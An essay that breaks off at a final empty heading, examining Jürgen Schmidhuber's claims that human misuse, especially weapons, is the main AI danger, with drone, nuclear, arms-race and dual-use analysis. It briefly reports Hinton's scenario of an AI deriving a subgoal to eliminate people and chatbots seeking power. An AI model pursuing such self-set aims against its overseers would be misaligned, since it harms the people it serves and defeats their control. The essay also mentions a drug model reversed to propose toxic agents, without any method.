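# Jürgen Schmidhuber on human misuse of AI and on military AI

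## Schmidhuber's position and how he has stated it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of present-day AI. In 1997 he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a recording, piece by piece and learns what to remember for later. Apple's Siri and Google's translation service later used it. He is a scientific director of the research institute IDSIA in Switzerland, and since 2021 he has also headed the AI initiative at Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. He has long accused Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, of republishing other people's ideas without citing them.

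Schmidhuber expects machines to become far cleverer than people, but when interviewers ask him about the dangers of AI, he mostly talks about what people do to one another with it, especially in war. In 2023 and 2024, he said that people can turn AI into a weapon, but that nuclear weapons such as hydrogen bombs are much worse and worry him more. "Human misuse is the real danger" is a summary of his position, not a quotation.

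### Misuse and loss of control

Arguments about AI risk often conflate misuse with loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI against other people. Loss of control is when an AI system causes harm by pursuing aims that no person gave it or that people can no longer correct.

If someone sends a drone to pick one face out of a crowd and kill that person, and it does, the machine has worked as intended and the case is one of misuse. Hinton's main fear, by contrast, is that things could go fatally wrong without any bad actor. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a recent version of this fear. Hinton thinks a system with an ordinary goal may derive subgoals, or intermediate steps toward it, and that one of these might give it a reason to get rid of people.

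Misuse and loss of control differ in whose aim the harm serves. Either could in principle be large enough to pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. They also call for different remedies. Governments can try to counter misuse with treaties, export rules, policing and better defences, but these do little about a system its makers no longer control. Reducing that risk depends on how developers train, test and shut down their models.

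Schmidhuber does not always separate the two in his answers. In a 2023 interview, Hessie Jones suggested that the existential threat lay in how far humans control the technology, and mentioned some early cases of opportunism. He replied by discussing the history of weapons. The following year, he took audience questions at an event held by the Spanish bank BBVA, published in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024). One listener asked whether AI might become self-aware and escape human control. He said he did not have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He spent the rest of the answer explaining how a machine comes to have a model of itself, and did not return to the question of control.

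### The debate of spring 2023

His best-known remarks date from 2023, when a quick series of public warnings had made extinction front-page news. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed. Schmidhuber had himself signed an earlier and much narrower appeal, the institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which dealt only with autonomous weapons.

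Hinton's departure from Google became public a few weeks later. Fortune (2023) reported on 4 May that he had resigned so that he could speak about the danger of unchecked AI development. He had also changed his mind about AI, and now thought it was very close to human intelligence and likely to go far beyond it. In a BBC interview, covered by Chloe Taylor (2023), he described a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power.

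The Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words, followed in late May, and Fortune (2023) reprinted it that October. Hundreds of experts, including Hinton, who was listed first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording leaves open how extinction would happen, so people who feared only misuse could sign it as readily as those who feared loss of control.

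Hinton was also concerned about weapons, and in a television interview that autumn he called on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots. So he and Schmidhuber agree that armies will want AI. They disagree about whether there is something worse to fear than armies and whether anyone can hold the technology back.

Schmidhuber's first reply came before the Statement. In *Optimistic Rise Of Artificial Intelligence Is Not To Be Feared*, an interview in the Guardian Weekly of 12 May, Josh Taylor (2023) presented him as disagreeing with his worried contemporaries and arguing that AI's rise is inevitable and people should learn to embrace it. His tone was sharper by 15 June, when he recorded an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). He said that some of those writing the letters "are just seeking attention", because AI dystopias attract more of it than documentaries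 about AI in healthcare. The rest of his case does not depend on this claim about motives.

### Statements from 2011 to 2025

Most of Schmidhuber's statements on the subject are spoken replies to interviewers or audiences, and he repeats the same few examples. His oldest statement, however, is written. *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011) contains his answers to a user of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, who was emailing researchers to learn how seriously they took that risk. He answered "Low for the next few months" when asked how probable it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity.

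Schmidhuber also gave two later interviews. 田思奇 (2024), *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, is an interview for the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear, held during a visit to Shanghai. Schmidhuber and Scarfe (2025), *Jürgen Schmidhuber: How We Will Live with AIs*, is his second conversation with Tim Scarfe, the host of Machine Learning Street Talk. The claim in the last row of the table comes from a summary by getAbstract, a company that condenses books and talks, and the wording is not Schmidhuber's.

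| Date | Occasion | Claim in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2011 | Written answers to XiXiDu on LessWrong | Users will give AIs conflicting goals, so nobody can ensure that all AIs are friendly |
| 20 August 2017 | Letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed as a founder of the company Nnaisense | States should prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons |
| May 2023 | Interview with Josh Taylor for the Guardian | What is coming is inevitable |
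| 2023 | Interview with Hessie Jones | Weapons have always advanced with technology; nuclear warheads are the greater threat |
| 15 June 2023 (recorded) | Podcast with MLST | Nobody can stop AI, but people can channel it |
| 18 July 2024 | Interview with 田 for Jazzyear | People can weaponise AI, but it "currently" poses no new existential threat |
| 21 November 2024 (published) | Audience questions to Schmidhuber at the BBVA event | Nobody can prevent misuse or stop the arms race |
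| 16 January 2025 | Podcast by Schmidhuber and Scarfe | AI weapons are a serious concern, hydrogen bombs a more immediate one |

The conversation of January 2025 is Schmidhuber's latest known statement on misuse. He has since published on other matters. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026), a technical note dated September 2026, is about machines that improve their own methods of learning. Its abstract lists his results in that area chronologically and does not mention weapons.

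In the same month, the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction flared up again. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) attributes this to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at the AI company Anthropic. By 15 September, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) was describing a week of surging fear that AI might wipe out humanity. Some veterans of the field pushed back, including the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan, who told Cerf that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. Schmidhuber does not appear to have responded publicly to the new warnings.

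### The argument in outline

He came closest to stating the whole argument at the BBVA event. A listener, Esther, said she was concerned about the malicious use of AI and asked how "we" could prevent it. Schmidhuber replied, "We cannot prevent that, because there is no 'us,' the humans." He sees "only 8 billion different opinions about what is good for them", and some of the people who hold those opinions are fighting each other.

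In his reply, Schmidhuber objects to the word "we" in the question. Preventing a use of technology everywhere would require a single decision-maker for everybody, and he denies that humanity is one. He had made a similar point thirteen years earlier in the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he called attempts to guarantee that all AIs will be friendly "doomed", arguing that once a recipe for self-improving AI is public, many users will plug many different goals into it.

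With the other interviews filling the gaps, the argument has six steps.

1. People have conflicting aims, so some of them will use AI against others. The conflict is a matter of fact, and so is his example: Russia and Ukraine both fly drones equipped with AI, which can pick out camouflaged tanks that a human observer might miss. For people at war this is "about life and death", and from that he draws a forecast, that nobody will be able to stop them.

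2. Weapons have always developed in this way. To Jones he gave a list that starts with sticks and rocks and runs through gunpowder and cannons to rockets and drones. This is a claim about history. He turned it into a forecast as well by adding that the pattern will continue.

3. AI weapons are less destructive than nuclear ones. Here he compares two existing technologies, which makes the step a claim of fact, and he puts a limit on it: at the BBVA event he spoke only of AI weapons "currently visible on the horizon". When he goes on to say which of the two people should worry about, he is making a value judgement.

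4. The same tools serve defence. Whoever uses a new technology for their own ends, he told Jones, sooner or later faces it in the hands of opponents who have learnt to use it too. The getAbstract summary of the 2025 podcast has a related point about dual use, the property of serving both civilian and military or harmful purposes: an army can adapt vehicles that engineers designed to drive themselves on ordinary roads. Both are claims of fact. Neither amounts to saying that the defender comes out ahead, only that both sides end up with the tool.

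5. Most AI work is beneficial. He puts the beneficial share of AI research at 95 per cent and explains it by what he calls a commercial bias: companies must sell products that people want. The percentage is a claim of fact. That the bias will persist as AI grows more capable is a forecast, and there is a value judgement in treating what customers will pay for as good for them.

6. AI research therefore neither can nor should be stopped. "Cannot" is a forecast about an AI arms race, in which states develop military AI because they expect their rivals to do so. Each big power, in his account, will reason that if it holds back the others will go ahead and gain an advantage. "Should not" is a value judgement, which sets better medicine and easier lives against the harm that weapons do.

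The last step claims both that nobody can stop AI research and that nobody should, and a reader can accept one claim without the other. Schmidhuber has said several times that nobody can stop it. The argument for this rests on human conflict and rivalry between states, and if it holds, it would hold even if AI weapons were the worst ever built. The claim that nobody should stop the research depends on the benefits being large and the weapons being the lesser danger. It is partly an inference from Schmidhuber's enthusiasm for medical uses of AI and from the advice to embrace what is coming.

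He does not conclude that people should do nothing. He told the MLST podcast in June 2023 that AI "can be channeled in a very natural way that is good for humankind", by which he mainly meant through market forces. According to the programme, he also supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though he sees limits to how much anyone can control the goals of advanced systems. He also conceded that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever".

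When 田 told him a year later that some people see no room for trial and error with human-level AI, he compared them to people who refuse to have children because a baby might grow up to be a serial killer. He said people should educate AIs, like babies, in a friendly and responsible way, which he thought would greatly improve the chances of a good outcome but not guarantee one.

That comparison goes beyond the six steps, which concern AI controlled by people. Schmidhuber also discusses what he calls self-driven AI, systems that set their own goals instead of only imitating or serving people. He predicts that most of these systems will leave for space, where most of the matter and energy are.

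## Are AI weapons a smaller danger than nuclear weapons?

Schmidhuber thinks AI weapons are less dangerous than many people fear because they do far less damage than hydrogen bombs, and because both sides in a conflict end up with the same tools, so an attacker does not keep the advantage for long. Either reason could be true without the other. A weapon might do little damage and still be impossible to stop. The hydrogen bomb does enormous damage, and nobody has ever had a reliable defence against it.

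The second reason is based on the history of weapons, from sticks to drones, that he gave Hessie Jones in 2023. In the Guardian that May, he applied this to AI, saying that bad actors can use the tools but other people can use the same tools against them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons comes up in almost every interview. When 田 asked whether AI could pose threats comparable to nuclear weapons, Schmidhuber agreed that cheap AI-driven drones had already shown that people can weaponise AI. He was more afraid of hydrogen bombs on rockets, which can "wipe out a big city within seconds, without any AI". At the BBVA event he gave the example of a city of ten million people and added that nuclear bombs could wipe out most of civilisation within two hours. He did call drones that search a crowd for a single face "worrisome in many, many ways". The podcast released in January 2025 also has a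 segment on AI and hydrogen bombs, though according to Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) it is the second part of an interview filmed earlier.

Some well-known people rank AI as a greater danger than nuclear weapons, but they often mean AI in general rather than AI weapons. Panduro (2026), in *Bill Gates med ny advarsel*, reports a warning from Gates under a headline in which AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing. Gates wants compulsory monitoring and safety mechanisms in all AI models, so his worry is about AI in general. Yoshua Bengio's is too in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*, where the headline likens AI to nuclear weapons and Bengio talks about losing control. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, disagrees with Schmidhuber more directly. His interview with Der Spiegel, republished by the website Intervention, is about AI weapons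 and was originally titled "Perhaps Even More Dangerous Than Nuclear Bombs?"

### One bomb and ten million drones

If one hydrogen bomb kills everyone in a city of ten million, and a successful attack by a small drone kills one person, it would take ten million successful drone attacks to kill as many people as the bomb.

Ukraine makes about that many drones in a year. In July 2026, President Zelensky put annual output at 10 million and said he wants to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an on-board camera. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts this year's FPV production at 8 to 9 million.

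The figures for Russia are much lower, and probably leave out the small drones that soldiers fly at the front. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defence (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). In January the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia planned to make 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). All these numbers come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to advertise its own output and stress the threat from Russia's.

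The toll of ten million is probably too high for one bomb. The physicist David Gross, whose remarks appear in an appeal from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), said that each weapon deployed at the end of the Cold War was roughly 100 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The area that a blast flattens grows more slowly than the bomb's power, roughly with the power raised to two-thirds:

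100^(2/3) ≈ 22

The Hiroshima bomb devastated about 12 square kilometres, so a bomb 100 times as powerful would devastate about 260. At 10,000 people per square kilometre, that area would hold 2.6 million people, about a quarter of the city. The toll could be much higher, because heat from a large explosion reaches further than the blast, and fire and fallout would kill more people. Several bombs could certainly destroy the whole city, and according to Gross, about 70,000 were deployed at the end of the Cold War.

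The table uses both tolls and varies the share of drones that kill someone.

| Share of drones that kill one person | Drones needed for 2.6 million deaths | Drones needed for 10 million deaths | Years of Ukrainian output, at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.6 million | 10 million | 0.26 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 26 million | 100 million | 2.6 to 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 260 million | 1 billion | 26 to 100 |

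The top row is unrealistic. In the war in Ukraine, all weapons on both sides kill at most some hundreds of thousands of people a year. Even if drones caused every death, well under one in ten drones could kill anyone. Many drones miss, crash or lose their signal to jamming. Others hit vehicles and guns, or are used only for observation. Robots also do work that kills nobody. In Радіо Свобода's *Сирський оцінив перевагу Сил оборони над Росією за напрямком FPV-дронів*, Syrskyi says that ground robots handle a significant part of supply at the front.

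Death counts also leave out some of the effects of drones, such as soldiers spreading out and hiding from them. Russian troops used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, but the large number of drones has changed how they attack, according to РБК-Україна.

Most of these drones are not lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. An FPV drone has a pilot by definition, although software may help the pilot find a target or stay on it. Ten million is therefore a large overestimate of the number of AI weapons, and using it in the comparison favors the argument of people who fear them. Systems with more autonomy are coming, though. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, mentions a deal that gives Britain Ukrainian battlefield data for developing swarms of AI drones.

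Autonomy would mainly affect how quickly an attacker could kill. If each pilot made ten successful attacks a day, about 2,700 pilots could carry out ten million in a year. Doing it in one day would take a million pilots. An attacker with autonomous drones would need no pilots and would be limited by the number of drones, the means of getting them to the city and the defences there. Drones could then start to resemble a weapon of mass destruction, which may be why Schmidhuber limited his claim to the AI weapons now foreseeable.

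The table also doesn't show how likely anyone is to use either weapon. Drones kill people every day, while nobody has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war. Suppose, for illustration, that drones kill 50,000 people a year and that a nuclear attack would kill ten million. The expected number of deaths per year is then the same if the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 200. If the attack became a large nuclear war that killed a billion people, a chance of 1 in 20,000 would give the same number. Today's drones are the greater danger only if nuclear war is extremely unlikely, so Schmidhuber's first claim holds for the weapons that armies have now.

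### Does defence catch up?

His second claim is about the offence-defence balance, which is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. The war in Ukraine partly supports this claim, because drones are now used to defend against other drones. Powers cites the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that pays for interceptor drones, as saying that they cost under $2,000 each and bring down Russian attack drones such as the Geran. In May 2026 Ukraine reported downing 3,500 drones.

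The attackers are adapting too. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Syrskyi expects Russia to raise the share of jet-powered drones in its strikes to half, and Ukraine is preparing for a model that flies at 500 kilometres an hour. Russia can also send more drones. An order of 100,000 a year works out at over 8,000 a month, more than twice as many as Ukraine said it downed in May. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since Russia may not launch every drone in the year it orders it, but they show why a defender with a working interceptor can still face more drones than it can stop.

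Schmidhuber told Jones that each side ends up facing the same technology. This often happens, but it doesn't necessarily make either side safer. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and afterwards neither country could protect its cities from the other's bombs. The threat of retaliation held them back. Retaliation only deters attackers who have something to lose and expect to be identified, and a small group sending drones into a crowd may have nothing to lose or may not expect to be identified.

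The weaker side does not always get the technology in time, either, so examples of rivals copying one another's weapons come mostly from those who survived long enough to do it. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Mahdist soldiers in a morning and lost fewer than 50 of its own. The Mahdist state collapsed before it could acquire similar weapons.

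Even when a defence does come, people die while they wait for it. When German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the men in the trenches had no proper protection. Allied soldiers had improvised masks within days and much better ones the following year. How much the delay matters depends on the weapon. If a weapon kills at a steady rate, the damage is roughly that rate multiplied by the length of the delay, so a good defence that arrives after six months can still prevent most of the deaths in a long war. A hydrogen bomb does its damage at once, so a defence that arrives afterwards can't prevent it. If a weapon spreads by itself, each week of delay does more damage than the one before.

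So the history supports the modest conclusion that people usually find some answer to a new weapon if they have time. Schmidhuber expects this pattern to continue, but his forecast does not cover how long an answer to AI weapons will take or what will happen until then.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Schmidhuber often points out that hydrogen bombs can destroy cities "without any AI", but AI could still make it more likely that somebody launches them.

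AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in several ways. An AI system that looks for missile launches in satellite and radar data might raise a false alarm that officers trust too readily. AI might help a country find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and a government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. If AI speeds up planning on both sides, leaders may feel they have less time to decide. Gross said warning times at the end of the Cold War could be as short as 20 minutes.

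Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has raised the last of these concerns. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), he warned of "Dr. Strangelove scenarios" in which AI systems make critical decisions about using nuclear weapons. He wants humans to keep the final decision but fears that shorter decision times threaten meaningful human control. He also considers nuclear deterrence untested in an age of AI.

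A false alarm in 1983 shows what could be lost if people no longer had time to check a warning. Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. He had little time, but enough to notice that an attack with so few missiles made no sense. An AI system might have recognised the false alarm sooner, so better software could reduce the risk as well as add to it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

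US politicians introduced a bill in 2023 to ban federal spending on autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Bläsius, whose book on AI was reviewed by IMI (2026), a German organisation that studies militarisation, doubts that anyone could prevent such systems for good, even if governments wanted to. Schmidhuber's account of the arms race supports this doubt.

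He has not dealt with this objection in his known statements. Judging by his ranking, he could reply that the bomb still causes the deaths, and that governments should concentrate on reducing their arsenals. That would be a sensible policy, but it does not show that AI weapons are a smaller danger. If AI raised the yearly chance of losing a city of ten million by just 1 in 1,000, that would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, and those would count as a danger of AI. A small increase in the chance of a bomb being used matters more when the bomb is more destructive.

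### Biological weapons

Schmidhuber's main example of misuse is drones, which may be the wrong example for judging how bad misuse could get. Hinton fears that AI will let a small group design dangerous viruses. In remarks quoted by *AI Pioneer Hinton Warns Super-Intelligent AI Threatens Human Existence*, he imagines a cult that raises a few million dollars and designs a whole batch of them without needing a very skilled molecular biologist. He adds that a government would at least worry about retaliation. Schmidt has a similar fear about terrorists and hostile states, which he calls the "Osama Bin Laden" scenario in TweakTown's *Google's former chief warns AI could lead to a 'Bin Laden' style*.

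Hinton said in 2023 that it was hard to see how to prevent bad actors from using AI, and Fortune (2023) repeated the remark in a piece comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Schmidhuber said much the same at the BBVA event. But the two disagree about whether other people, with the same tools, can limit the harm afterwards.

Defenders might not be able to counter a virus soon enough. In January 2020 researchers published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. The first vaccine to complete large trials reached the British public that December, which was extraordinarily fast, but by then more than 1.5 million people had died. If nothing slows it, an outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks and a millionfold in twenty. Even if AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, vaccine makers would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

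The main weakness in the warnings is that attackers also have to turn a computer design into a virus and get it to spread, and many things can go wrong in a laboratory that a chatbot cannot observe. Hinton and Schmidt describe what could happen, but they do not measure how much AI helps a beginner or estimate how likely an attack is, so their remarks cannot show that biological misuse is a greater danger than nuclear war. They do show that the argument from drones is incomplete, because the limit of one victim per attack does not apply to a virus.

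The reply that best fits Schmidhuber's views, again an inference, draws on his enthusiasm for AI in medicine. The tools that help someone design a virus could also help doctors detect an outbreak and develop treatments, and far more people work on detection and treatment than on designing viruses. This is a good reason to expect a defence. But attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect billions of people and may have to start when the virus is already spreading.

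### What the ranking settles

Even if Schmidhuber is right that hydrogen bombs are the greater danger, AI weapons could still be a very serious one. A city that faces both is worse off than a city that faces only hydrogen bombs.

Schmidhuber could answer that people have limited attention and money and should spend them on the worst problem first. He has not put it quite like that, but it fits what he told MLST in June 2023, that he was much more worried about 60-year-old technology. This has some force as advice about priorities, but it would have more if nuclear weapons and AI competed for the same money and experts, which they mostly do not. Priorities also depend on what effort can change, so a modest danger that governments can still reduce easily may deserve more of their time than a larger one on which they are stuck.

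If the AI weapons now in sight cannot do anything like the damage of a hydrogen bomb, they do not justify placing extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, as the 2023 Statement on AI Risk does. Its signatories need a different reason, such as engineered viruses or loss of control. Schmidhuber's ranking is not an argument against limits on autonomous weapons, however. He supported such limits in 2017, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter to the United Nations, even though hydrogen bombs were just as destructive then.

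## Do buyers steer AI towards good uses, and can military AI be restrained?

In one answer at the BBVA event, Schmidhuber said that he expects markets to keep most AI useful and that he doubts governments can keep it out of weapons. These claims are in some tension, because armies also buy AI.

At the BBVA event, Schmidhuber put the share of AI research that goes into better weapons at five per cent, and said that 95 per cent is "really about making human lives easier". He attributed this to commercial bias, saying that people buy only what they think is good for them. He had already given the Guardian the 95 per cent figure in May 2023.

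He gave no basis for the numbers on either occasion. They also add up to 100, which leaves no room for other research, such as work on surveillance or work with no particular use in mind. He probably meant something like "a little" and "nearly all".

### Checking the 95 per cent

One rough check is money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend roughly $700 billion between them on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. For the 2026 fiscal year, the US Defense Department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. On those numbers the military share is

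13.4 / (13.4 + 700) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 per cent. Other armies spend money on AI too, and most of them don't publish how much. If military spending worldwide were five times the American request, the share would be about 9 per cent, so 5 per cent is at least believable.

Spending is a poor guide to research, though. Most of the $700 billion buys chips, buildings and power equipment, and the same data centre can serve a hospital and an air force. Much of the $13.4 billion buys aircraft and boats. Research can produce a new method that costs very little to find but ends up in millions of devices, as LSTM did after starting in a student's thesis. Schmidhuber said that the big companies mostly work on applications and "maybe not so much fundamental research", so his argument about markets applies better to products than to research.

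### Dual use

Because the same methods have civilian and military uses, it is doubtful that anyone could divide the research cleanly. At the BBVA event, Schmidhuber listed good uses of his group's methods, including predicting from satellite and drone images how many people will burn down parts of the Amazon. For a programmer, that is much the same task as finding camouflaged tanks in Ukraine.

Another of his examples was a neural network that learns chemistry from past experiments. Chemists can then run it backwards: they specify a property they want, such as soaking up carbon dioxide, and the network suggests how to get it. In 2022 staff at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for drugs, reported that they had changed a similar system to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve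 agent VX.

The best evidence on how often research crosses over is about surveillance, which differs from weapons but has some of the same customers. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) took the papers from 1990 to 2020 from the leading conference in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. They found the patents that cited these papers and searched those patents for words that indicate surveillance.

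Of the 1990s papers cited by at least one patent, 50 per cent were cited by a surveillance patent. For 2010s papers, the share was 79 per cent. Patents also cited far more papers from the 2010s, so the number cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840.

In a study published in Nature in 2025, Kalluri and colleagues also read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line. According to the journal's press release, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people.

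These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The 79 per cent covers only papers cited by at least one patent. A patent counted if it contained a single word from the list, and patent lawyers like to mention as many uses as they can think of. "Data about people" includes pictures of offices and roads.

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, reached a much lower figure by looking at what researchers were working on. They used software to identify the tasks in about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and found that 5.5 per cent dealt with six tasks that lend themselves to watching people, such as recognising faces and counting crowds. But they left out general-purpose tasks such as detecting objects, which about half of the 2019 papers dealt with, and techniques such as cleaning up grainy images,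 which also work on surveillance footage.

About one computer-vision paper in twenty is about surveillance, but four in five of the computer-vision papers that patents cite are cited in a surveillance patent. Schmidhuber's 5 per cent could likewise be right as the share of researchers who set out to improve weapons, even though armies can use far more than 5 per cent of AI research.

### What buyers leave out

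The commercial bias also doesn't account for harm to third parties, a problem economists know well, because buyers only compare what a product is worth to them with its price. Suppose a face-recognition system costs 60 to make, is worth 100 to the company that buys it, and does 70 worth of harm to the people it is used to watch. At any price between 60 and 100, the buyer and seller both gain, so the sale goes ahead, even though it leaves everyone taken together worse off by 30.

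Weapons are an extreme case because the customer is paying to harm somebody else. An army that buys a drone thinks the drone is good for the army, so the sale fits Schmidhuber's rule. He could fairly reply that a weapon can be good for a whole country when the country is defending itself, but the attacking army is also satisfied with the weapons it bought.

Laws can close part of the gap, and some of Schmidhuber's favourite examples depend on them. He told the BBVA audience that there is "a huge regulation effort" in healthcare, and that AI systems will have to pass tests before they can work without a doctor. He also said that Spain made airbags compulsory once it was clear how many lives they saved. Companies developed these products to sell them, but regulators decided when they were good enough. Armies face much less regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems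 built purely for military use.

### When the customer is an army

Companies can refuse to sell AI to armies, and several large ones used to. After employee protests, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also loosened its rules but kept two limits. Its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute that followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and it refused.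 On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Two courts have since disagreed about this. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon's move was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law.

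In this case the buyer, the Pentagon, pressed for fewer limits. It could take its money elsewhere, and it had legal powers that ordinary customers lack. A company that refuses can keep its own model out of a weapon, at some loss to itself, but it can't keep AI out of weapons if a competitor agrees to the contract. That puts companies in much the same position as the states in the arms race Schmidhuber describes.

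### The arms race as a game

Schmidhuber expects each big power to arm for fear that the others will. "So you can't really stop that arms race," he told the BBVA audience.

Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table shows it for two states, using invented numbers. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for state A, and the second is how good it is for state B. Higher is better.

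| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. So whatever B does, A does better by arming, and the same is true for B. Both therefore arm and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

A penalty can change this. Suppose a treaty punishes states that arm, for instance with sanctions, and inspectors catch them some of the time. Arming gains a state 1 point whatever its rival does, so holding back becomes the better choice if

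chance of getting caught × penalty > 1

If inspectors catch half the violators, a penalty of just over 2 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10. It is hard to think of anyone who could impose a penalty that large on a nuclear power.

Verification can help even without penalties, because states deal with each other for years. Suppose two states each get 3 points a year while both hold back, and each holds back only as long as it sees the other doing so. A state that arms secretly gets 4 points a year until its rival notices and arms too, after which both get 2. If the rival notices within a year, cheating benefits only a government that cares very little about the future, but cheating is much more tempting if detection takes ten years.

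What Schmidhuber said about the big powers also fits a different game. Some governments might prefer a world without autonomous weapons to one in which only they have them, and arm only because they fear a rival. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table shows this case. A's best response to a rival that holds back is then to hold back too, though it should still arm if the rival arms. These governments would not need penalties, only good evidence that the others were holding back. So whether the race can be stopped depends partly on what governments want, and Schmidhuber assumes that they want the advantage.

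Good evidence would be hard to get in either game. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a drone with a human pilot and one that chooses its own targets may be the same aircraft with different software, which a soldier could change between an inspection and a battle. There are also more than two players. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some autonomous weapons. A treaty between states would give these people no reason to hold back, although it might make the parts harder to find.

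### The letter of 2017

Schmidhuber signed the letter asking governments to prevent an arms race. Seven years later, he called the arms race unstoppable. He had founded Nnaisense in Switzerland, and the other signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk, had also founded or ran robotics or AI companies. The Future of Life Institute addressed the letter to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects.

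The members had just set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons. The signatories urged them to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race in these weapons" and to protect civilians from misuse. They also regretted that the group's first meeting, due the next day, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions.

Someone can want an arms race prevented and still expect the attempt to fail. The signatories asked governments to try and did not predict whether they would succeed, though they warned that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close". By 2024 both armies in Ukraine were using AI in their drones, and Schmidhuber may have decided that this had already happened. This is a guess, because he did not mention the letter at the BBVA event. If he still wants restraint, his forecast is not a good reason to give up on it, since a treaty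 that only slows an arms race, or rules out the worst weapons, may be well worth having.

### How earlier limits have fared

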